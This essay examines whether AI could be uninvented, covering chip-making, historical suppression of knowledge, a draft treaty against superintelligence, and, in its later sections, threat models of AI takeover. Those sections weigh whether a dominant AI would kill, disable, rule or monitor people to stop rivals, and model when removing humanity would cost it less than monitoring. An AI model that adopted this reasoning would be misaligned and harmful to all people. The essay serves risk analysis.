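China cannot buy ASML's EUV lithography machines and is trying to build its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project had built a prototype. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. Asia Times adds that they finished it in early 2025 and it fills almost an entire factory floor. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

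James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had produced no chips by August 2026. A separate company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in October. It produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Commercial machines need at least 250 watts. The experts in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

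China has not finished the project even with former ASML staff, old parts and a great deal of money, which supports the idea that chipmaking depends on people who have done it before. Rebuilders without any of these would presumably take longer, though they might have the advantage of being able to study every surviving machine openly.

However, experts have recently been too pessimistic about an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production. "Mass production" may overstate the output, because James gives China's output of lithography machines as five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

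AI doesn't depend on EUV. Manufacturers can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation with older DUV machines by exposing a wafer several times. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is one of these chips and was made without EUV. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the even older V100. Losing EUV would make frontier training slower and more expensive, but would set chipmaking back by less than ten years.

### How long a lack of hardware could last

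China also offers some evidence of how well people can manage with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Yet Chinese companies make many of the best open models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months. Smuggled chips and distillation have probably helped, so having a tenth of the hardware may hold developers back more than this gap suggests, but it has clearly not stopped skilled developers from building strong models.

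Even the loss of every AI data centre would be temporary if the chip factories survived. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a few weeks of production would supply enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Building a data centre and connecting it to power would take longer, perhaps one or two years.

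If the most advanced factories and ASML were gone too, people could go back to older machines and might need five to fifteen years to return to today's frontier. A model like GPT-3 would take about a year, because they would need only a few hundred gaming cards.

To put even small models out of reach, an adversary would have to remove almost every computer as well as the chip factories. An AI that did this would also lose its own supply of replacement chips, unless it had already built a separate one. Engineers took nearly sixty years to get from the first integrated circuits to the V100. People who remembered how to make such chips might need twenty to forty years, because modern factories use computers to design chips and run the machines that make them, so they would have to build several simpler generations of chips first.

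That is also long enough for tacit knowledge to disappear, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for nuclear weapons, so AI would be uninvented even if the textbooks survived. To keep AI uninvented, the adversary would have to find and destroy every new chip factory for as long as people kept trying to build them.

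## Laws, secrecy and surveillance as ways to keep knowledge from being used

Destroying every chip factory is an extreme way to stop people from using what they know. Governments have more often used suppression, which leaves people with their knowledge and equipment but makes it illegal to share or use them. One of the longest-running examples concerns nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data". It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the government decides to release. Unlike most official secrets, which somebody has to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret". This rule obliged the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment to get security clearances.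 People who disclose restricted data can go to prison. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

At first publishers tended to give in. In 1950, for example, *Scientific American* changed an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request, and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

The government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article by the journalist Howard Morland, and the magazine fought the suit. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Morland maintained that everything in the article came from unclassified sources, but the government replied that it still revealed restricted data. In March Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article. He acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights,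 but thought that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The ban soon failed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator pointing out where the information had already appeared. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

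The lawsuit delayed publication by about eight months and signalled to everyone who followed it that Morland had got something important right. The law has probably worked better at protecting details that only weapons designers know, because the designers hold security clearances and could lose their careers. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but treaties and the difficulty of making the nuclear material explain much of that, and nobody knows how much secrecy contributed.

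A similar law for AI would come much later in the technology's history. In 1946 most of the people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for a government. The basic methods of AI are already in textbooks around the world, so a born-secret rule could protect only new discoveries and whatever AI companies have not yet published.

### Encryption

The US government also tried to hold back encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, few people outside governments and armies had the best methods. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to communicate securely.

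Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but until 1996 the government classed most of it as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials refused most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*. A key of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible keys, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A computer that tried a billion keys a second would need these times:

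| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

The limit therefore allowed foreigners to buy encryption that would stop a casual snoop but not an intelligence agency.

Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because copies of his free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), had reached other countries, then dropped the case. Officials found printed code harder to restrict. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk. The State Department allowed the book but restricted the disk, though both contained the same source code, the text that programmers write and computers translate into a working program.

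PGP's makers used this distinction in 1997, when they printed the program's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Hoffman, who worked for the company, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that its lawyers said the export rules could not stop anyone from sending a book abroad. A few months before the printing, the government had confirmed that printed code was exempt but reserved the right to restrict code in a form that machines could scan. Volunteers in Europe scanned the book and rebuilt the program.

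Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the encryption export rules in court because he wanted to publish his own encryption method. The main question was whether source code is speech. Programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but it also controls what a computer does. Grimmett (2001), in *Encryption Export Controls*, reports that a federal court sided with Bernstein in 1996 and that an appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The dissenting judge thought most people used such code as a tool and seldom to express anything. That September the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In February 2000 officials told Bernstein that he could post the code. The case therefore never produced a final ruling on whether the government may restrict source code.

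In September 1999 the US government announced that it would lift almost all export limits on ordinary commercial encryption of any key length. By then more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products that were, on average, about as good as American ones, so anyone determined to get strong encryption could buy it elsewhere. American companies were losing sales, and one forecast put the cost at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. A majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end the limits.

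The limits on encryption did have an effect, however. Large companies made weaker versions of their products for customers abroad. Many smaller ones couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well. Kehl and colleagues wrote their history to warn against new limits, but they acknowledge that the old ones let the government delay the spread of strong encryption. The knowledge was public from 1976, yet for much of the 1990s most people used products that did not take full advantage of it.

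That delay depended on companies obeying the law, and they would probably obey a law on AI too. AI is also easier to restrict in one respect, because a frontier model needs thousands of chips, while strong encryption runs on any computer. But a ban on sharing the methods would have all the weaknesses of the encryption rules, and microgpt, at 200 lines, would be even easier to print than PGP.

### Restraint by researchers

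Researchers can also choose to withhold their work. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released them in stages and published the largest that November.

Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version without waiting, to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Other researchers argued that publishing dangerous work would help people defend themselves. They borrowed this argument from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public soon afterwards.

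*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that argument holds. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. It therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can get people to adopt it.

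Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a correction within weeks and distribute it automatically. Other discoveries do not, such as a researcher's 2003 demonstration of how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, which few owners would do. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was likely to benefit less from openness than computer security does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing science.

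Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because if everybody reasons from what others will do, nobody holds back. This is a good rule for a field that can coordinate, but OpenAI's restraint could not bind anyone else, as the two students at Brown showed. Restraint also has to come before publication, so it can no longer keep the transformer secret.

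Laboratories have become more secretive since then, though largely for commercial reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI to keep competitors from benefiting from them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote that one reason he left DeepMind was that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years.

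Such departures can defeat the purpose of secrecy, because a researcher whose paper is held back for six months may join a competitor in the meantime and take their experience with them. Zeki, a company that tracks researchers' careers, suggested to Fortune that the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

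### A treaty against AI research

A government could go further and ban the research itself. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is meant to prevent anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

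The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would be illegal, and another GPT-3 or SmolLM3 would need permission, but anyone could still train a small GPT-2. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 processors outside a monitored building. Running at the speed of the chips that trained SmolLM3, 16 H100s would take 36 days to perform 10²² operations and almost ten years to perform 10²⁴. A group could secretly train something like GPT-3 on them in a little over three years.

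Limits on compute would weaken as training methods improved. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after n years a run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

This reaches 10²², the level below which nobody monitors runs, in a little over four years. Progress may be slower for small runs, which have benefited less from past improvements. But one important discovery could undermine the limits without warning. The transformer alone may have saved as much compute as two ordinary years of progress.

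The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. This would include research on better AI chips, new ways to make them, and methods for training a model on scattered computers. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The ban targets new advances, so existing textbooks would remain available.

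Checking that nobody does forbidden research would be much harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to do it. Inspectors could interview researchers, work inside AI companies and use software to search code for new training methods. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families, or run sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Some of these methods are weak, such as lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

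The small number of experts would make it easier to keep their knowledge from being used. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to building frontier models. Governments could also pay these experts to do other work. In 1994 several governments set up a centre to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills.

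Many useful experiments, however, are too small to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to come up with about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The treaty would let anybody own that many without monitoring. Researchers working in secret could therefore find promising methods, though they could not test them at full scale.

Fear of punishment might do more than detection. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, since most researchers and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in the same proportion, the hundredfold saving that would take four years at today's pace would take between 42 and 420 years. It would probably take less time than that. When many people work on the same problems, some of their effort is wasted, so removing 90% of them would reduce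 progress by less than 90%. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, and a secret project could run as many copies of them as its hardware allowed.

### Objections to the treaty

The most obvious objection is that governments would never agree to it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even with an agreement, a government could run a secret project. The draft makes this easier by requiring the consensus of an executive council before a suspected site can be inspected. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies to detect a violation.

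Delay also makes the plan harder to carry out. The draft mainly restricts training because, when it was written, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research, so running them looked safe. Once models can do the research themselves, inspectors have to watch what people use them for, which is a much larger and more intrusive job.

Others would object to the loss of freedom, since governments would track researchers' jobs, question them and decide what they may teach. US courts would have to decide whether a ban on publishing AI methods violates the right to free speech. The Bernstein rulings suggest that some judges would say it does, but Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive* shows that a judge may accept a ban if the danger seems great enough.

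Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligent AI, perhaps fewer than ten people, would have power that nobody could check. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks such an AI is likely to arrive soon. Anyone who doubts this would see a definite loss of liberty in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

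### Bostrom on surveillance

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom wrote that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent," so people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

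Bostrom's hypothesis is that there is at least one possible technology that, once invented, will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. He considers it an open question whether this is true. As an illustration, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If the government banned physics to protect the secret, students would wonder what it was hiding, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Bostrom concludes that censorship can at best delay the discovery. He thinks giving up all research is also unrealistic, and would itself be a catastrophe.

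Even if people cannot forget a dangerous technology or stop discovering new ones, they might still stop anyone from using it. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can send the police. He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of world output. Research could then continue without giving up the technology, because the police would catch anyone who misused the results.

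Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He warns that it could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or allow a majority to impose its views on everyone, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. His argument also fits bombs better than AI, because it concerns acts that more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of, such as destroying a city. Many people want to build better AI, including large companies with respectable reasons. A training program also looks much like other software, so the police would have to understand what a programmer was doing as well as see it.

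### Suppression across generations

Secrecy, treaties and surveillance work only as long as somebody enforces them. But if enforcement outlasted everyone with practical experience of building AI, the technology might be uninvented, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for nuclear weapons.

A ban would have to survive for a long time first. If it has a probability p of collapsing in any year, the chance that it lasts n years is

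(1 − p)ⁿ

A ban with a 1% annual risk of collapse has a 55% chance of surviving 60 years, or about two generations. The chance falls to 30% if the annual risk is 2%, and to 5% if the annual risk is 5%. The American limits on encryption ended 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. The rule on nuclear secrets has lasted 80 years, but the government has employed weapons designers throughout, so it is not an example of a skill dying out under a ban.

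The outcome would also depend on what people were still allowed to do. Under the proposed treaty, students could keep training small models, and companies could train somewhat larger ones with permission. After 60 years nobody would remember how to keep 100,000 chips working on a single training run, but many people would know how to train a network and could understand the old papers. If they had the chips, they would probably need years rather than decades to return to the frontier of 2026.

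A ban on all AI training would come closer to uninventing AI. It would have to stop anyone with a gaming graphics card from training a small GPT-2 in 41 hours, which would require something like Bostrom's panopticon. It would also have to cover textbooks and saved models. Bostrom expected that even if people forgot how to make his imaginary bomb, they would rediscover it once they resumed physics research.

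Enforcing a ban would preserve some of the knowledge. An inspector who had never trained a model would struggle to tell a forbidden training program from a legal one, so inspectors would have to study AI and teach their successors for as long as the ban lasted. Any of them could use that knowledge to build the AI they were supposed to prevent. A ban could continue after human expertise was gone only if machines did the inspecting, for example if a dominant AI did the monitoring.

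## Does it follow that the people must be removed or controlled?

An AI that enforced such a ban itself would have to keep doing so for as long as people could build a rival. In a 2023 blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that is completely indifferent to people. He writes that humanity could "cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". The second could be a match for the first, even if people alone were not. He adds in a footnote that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them building one, when they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

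The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, is a little more cautious in *The Problem*. It calls people a potential threat to any superintelligence because they could build a second one with different goals. MIRI thinks the first would probably get rid of all rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so, but leaves open what it would do otherwise.

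Both treat rivalry as one reason among several, and worry mainly that an AI would use up the resources people need to live. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) bases its case on this kind of indifference and does not mention rival AIs. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, without any ill will toward the orangutans. So even if the argument about rivals fails, an AI might still kill people for another reason.

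The argument concerns future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. However, Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### The argument in steps

Soares and MIRI give the beginning and end of the argument but do not discuss whether anyone could erase the knowledge. With that step added, it runs:

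1. A rival AI would be a serious threat to the dominant one.
2. People can build a rival for as long as they have the capacity.
3. Nobody can erase the knowledge from every record.
4. So the dominant AI can end the capacity only by acting on people.
5. Anyone can learn how to build AI.
6. So the dominant AI must act on everyone.

A rival might not be a serious threat. It would start with fewer chips and less experience, and the dominant AI might by then be too strong for any newcomer to challenge, which is the other outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares consider in *Instrumental Convergence*. But this section assumes that a rival would be a serious threat, since otherwise the dominant AI would have no reason to worry about what people know.

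People can, by definition, build a rival while they have the capacity to do so, but the capacity required is large. A student's copy of GPT-2 would not be a threat. A serious rival would have to be at least as capable as a frontier model, and probably much more so. At present, that requires hundreds of specialists working together, tens of thousands of chips or more, and as much electricity as a town uses.

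The claim about records is true of the published methods, for the reasons given earlier, but less certain for what the frontier companies keep secret. Even if every record survives, it doesn't follow that the AI has to remove or control people. The main gap in the argument is that building AI requires hardware as well as knowledge, so if the AI cannot erase the knowledge, it can still remove the capacity by taking away the hardware.

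MIRI's policy proposals rely on the same fact. In *The Problem* and its draft treaty, MIRI proposes that governments prevent a superintelligence by controlling hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares also propose legal limits on how many graphics processors anyone may link together, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of these measures requires killing people or erasing what they know. If human governments could stop AI development this way, a superintelligence presumably could too.

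Soares could reply that governments would have an easier task than the AI. Most people would obey a ban that their governments adopted, and many would help to enforce it. People living under an AI that had taken power from them would have a strong motive to evade its controls. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks in the footnote to his post. MIRI also wants its ban to last only until people know how to build a superintelligence safely, while the AI would want its ban to last forever. These differences make monitoring harder for the AI, but the AI in the argument is far more capable than any government.

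The fact that anyone can learn to build AI also does not mean that the AI must act on everyone. Almost any able student could learn to train a small model, but nobody can build a frontier model alone. The AI has to prevent a large group from assembling a large amount of hardware, and it can do that by finding the project, whoever the members are. Similarly, nuclear inspectors watch reactors and enrichment plants, and do not need to know which physics students might one day want to build a bomb.

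### If people can rebuild the hardware

Taking away the hardware once would not be enough, because people who know how to make chips can make more. An AI that destroyed the factories and then ignored people could face a rival within a generation, by the rough estimates given earlier. It would have to keep stopping people from rebuilding, which means controlling what they do.

This reply is correct, but the control it calls for could be narrow. Rebuilding is slow, so an AI would have many chances to notice. Suppose a secret chip factory and data centre take at least five years to build, and the AI inspects every region twice a year. That gives it ten chances. If each inspection has an even chance of missing the project, independently of the others, the chance that all ten miss it is

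0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The inspections would not really be independent, since people who had fooled one inspector would probably fool the next in the same way. Even so, a slow and conspicuous task is much easier to prevent than a quick and private one. The AI would not have to read anybody's mail to find a chip factory.

The chips that already exist would be a bigger problem, since people could train a frontier model on a hidden 1% of them. But they would have to gather those chips in a few places and find more than 200 megawatts to run them, which would be hard to conceal. The danger would also fade as the chips wore out, so an AI could eventually stop looking for them, though it would always have to look for new factories.

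Better training methods would weaken the AI's controls, just as they would weaken the limits in the draft treaty, so the AI might have to watch small experiments as well as large buildings. That would be far more intrusive and closer to the surveillance of everyone that Bostrom described. Whether it would be necessary depends on what makes a rival dangerous. If a rival is dangerous only when it is nearly as powerful as the dominant AI, better methods would not help people much, because the dominant AI could use them too, on far more hardware. But if any system above some fixed level of capability could do serious damage, for example by escaping onto the dominant AI's own computers, each improvement would bring people closer to that level.

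It follows from the reply that an AI worried about rivals would need lasting control over some of what people do. How much it would need to control depends on how small a dangerous project could be.

### What "control" could mean

The word "control" covers very different situations, and so does "removing" people. At least four are worth separating:

| | What happens to people | Could they still build a rival? | What the AI must keep doing |
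|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | They die | No, if nobody survives | Nothing, once it is sure of that |
| Disabling | They live but lose abilities that building AI requires | No, while the loss lasts | Prevent the abilities from returning, including in later generations |
| Ruling | They live, and the AI decides in general what they may do | Only with its permission | Govern them |
| Monitoring | They run most of their own affairs, but the AI watches a few activities such as chipmaking | Only if it fails to notice | Watch those activities and stop the forbidden ones |

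Any of these would prevent a rival if it worked. To show that an AI must kill people, the argument would have to rule out the other three, and its six steps don't do that. The most it shows is that the AI must at least monitor some activities. If even small experiments were dangerous, monitoring might have to expand until it was hard to tell apart from ruling people.

Monitoring also assumes that the AI is already very powerful. An AI that can close any chip factory in the world against the wishes of its owners and government has in effect already taken over. People might still elect parliaments and run schools, but they would have no say on the question that mattered most to the AI. Hospitals, power grids and farms all depend on computers, so a ban that covered ordinary chips could kill many people even if the AI meant no harm. Banning only large clusters of fast chips would do much less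 damage.

The boundary between disabling people and killing them is also unclear. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts some changes to a living person as death. One of his examples is an AI altering someone's mind without their informed consent, so much that they become an extremely different person. By that definition, some ways of disabling people would count as killing them.

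### Would an AI that took over kill everyone?

Several researchers who think a takeover is a serious danger doubt that everyone would die in one. In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. He thought Soares had explained poorly why the chance was that high and had given no good reason to think it was 99%.

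Christiano's main point is that an AI would lose very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the resources available to it by between a trillionth and a billionth. The largest setback from keeping the Earth habitable would be a delay in the AI's expansion into space, probably closer to a month than a year. A delay loses resources because distant galaxies gradually move out of reach as the universe expands. As a rough calculation, if the reachable resources shrink over about 10 billion years, waiting a year loses about one ten-billionth of them, and waiting a month loses less than a hundred-billionth.

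He thought people were an equally minor threat to a powerful AI. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies.

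A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 0.8 terawatts. A police force that used the same amount would take about 4% of the roughly 20 terawatts that the world now produces, a noticeable loss for an AI that depended on today's power stations. For an AI that could collect all the Sun's light, it would take about two parts in a quadrillion of that power. Christiano's figures therefore apply to an AI that has already grown enormously, and much less to one that has only just taken over.

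#### Bargaining

An AI might also keep people alive because they were useful. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), to which Soares was partly replying, the AI researcher Katja Grace examined the common argument that an AI would not trade with people, just as people do not trade with ants. She pointed out that ants could do much useful work, such as cleaning places people cannot reach, but that people cannot trade with them because nobody can explain the job to them. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so that obstacle would not exist.

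Soares replied that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart and make a better trading partner from the material. MIRI adds that the usual economic argument for trade fails when one side can gain more by overpowering the other. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 sacks of grain, while a person can make one chip or ten sacks. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip for each sack it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI buys ten sacks at half a chip each, it saves five chips and the person also gains. But if the land and energy that support the person could instead run a machine that makes 50 chips an hour, the AI would gain ten times as much by taking the land and energy.

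Soares notes that the horse population fell sharply after the invention of the car. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. Grace's argument is therefore most convincing while an AI still needs people to run mines, factories and power stations. Once its own machines can do this work, trade protects people less.

Some of the proposed bargains do not require people to offer anything themselves. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might meet aliens who would reward it for sparing humanity. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Soares accepts that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but finds the general reasoning confused. These possibilities are too speculative to support more than a very weak expectation either way.

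#### Slight concern for people

If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, even an AI that cared about them very slightly might do it. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on protecting the environment and on many other things that benefit them little. He also argued that developers train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind, so it would be surprising if this training produced no care for people at all. Humans are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, and they care a little about weaker creatures.

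Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a concern, or keep it as it became more capable. If it did, its other preferences would probably distort the concern. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them to suit its taste. An AI could also interpret "giving people what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish, including one that destroys everyone, hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or copy their minds into a simulation and let the first person to master it become a permanent dictator.

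This is a good argument against expecting a pleasant future from an AI that cares slightly about people. It is weaker as an argument that everyone would die, because people survive in most of these examples. The AI decides how they live, so the examples fit "controlled" better than "removed". In another exchange, Soares conceded to Christiano that their discussion had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing people and warp them. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it more likely that the AI would never come to care about people even slightly.

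#### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tried to put the considerations together. He defined takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and estimated the chance of human extinction from each of three causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people, or change them in ways as bad as death | 4% |
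| Killing people helps the AI to take power or keep it | 5%, if its industrial expansion does not cause extinction |

If the causes are independent, the combined chance is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

which is close to his rounded total of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die. That adds another 26% or so, and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

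The fear of rivals belongs in the table's last row, because building another AI is one way people could threaten an AI's hold on power. Greenblatt thought this category of killing might leave most people dead or almost nobody, and guessed that it would kill about 25% of people on average. But he put the chance of it killing everyone at only 5%. An AI slightly threatened by people may kill a great many of them without needing to kill them all. It might even benefit from killing fewer, for instance if it needed human allies for a time.

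Most of the disagreement is about the industrial expansion. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and thought such a motive would be enough about 80% of the time, which gives a combined chance of about 70%. The motive might fail if the AI was too impatient to accept a short delay. An AI that valued everything 10% less for each year of delay would lose almost 1% of the total value by waiting a month, far more than a billionth. The motive might also fail if several AIs were racing one another and none could risk slowing down.

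A sceptical reader replied to the Redwood Research notes that the chance of even a small motive was no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that if developers did enough right for an AI to still care about people after becoming superintelligent, there would probably be no takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% in Greenblatt's calculation leaves a 12% chance that the AI has a sufficient motive to spare people. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of a small motive, which nobody knows how to measure. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%.

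Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt offers these figures as reassurance. Christiano wrote that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt expects that survivors would still lose power over their future.

### Weak and strong AIs

Christiano gave more specific reasons than Soares why an AI might kill people. He thought the most likely was a conflict between powerful AIs, in which each had to grab resources quickly to avoid losing. Another was that a weak AI might find it hard to be sure that people were no threat without killing them, though he thought this would hardly matter for a very powerful AI.

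The fear of human-built rivals is therefore strongest when an AI is not far ahead of people. But such an AI probably still needs people to run the power stations and make replacement chips, and would eventually stop working without them. By the time it no longer needs them, it may be strong enough to monitor them with little effort. The most dangerous period would be between these two stages, when the AI could manage without people but could not yet be confident of stopping them from building a rival. That period could be long if robots took over industry quickly while the AI's lead was still small. If its lead grew faster than its robot workforce, there might be no such period.

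Soares's argument also works best if there is a single dominant AI. If several AIs share power, each already has rivals, and removing people would not get rid of those rivals. The AIs might still agree to prevent people from building another. A commenter on the post compared them to European powers, which fought one another but still subdued the inhabitants of their colonies, and argued that several competing AIs might not be very different from one for the people concerned.

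### One-off removal and permanent monitoring

Soares thinks it is easier to remove people once than to monitor them forever. A simple model shows when this would be true. It measures every loss as a percentage of the total value the AI places on its position, so 100% means losing everything.

Removal has three costs: the resources it uses, c; the chance that the attempt goes wrong and the AI loses its position, q; and the value of whatever people would have provided, including anything the AI cares about for their sake, v. As a rough total,

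cost of removal = c + q + v

For monitoring, let s be the share of its resources that the AI spends on it each year, and h the yearly chance that a rival gets through and the AI loses everything. Let d be its discount rate, which is how much less it values something for each year it has to wait. Then

cost of monitoring = (d × s + h) / (d + h)

The numerator is one year's spending on monitoring plus the expected loss in that year. Dividing by d + h gives the total over all future years, with later years counting for less because they are further away and because the AI may have lost its position by then.

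The table applies these formulas to four invented AIs, all with a discount rate of 2% a year:

| The AI | Monitoring | Removal | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still depends on human industry | 23% | 82% | Monitoring |
| Independent of people but only a little stronger | 23% | 12% | Removal |
| Far stronger and completely indifferent | One billionth | One ten-billionth | Removal |
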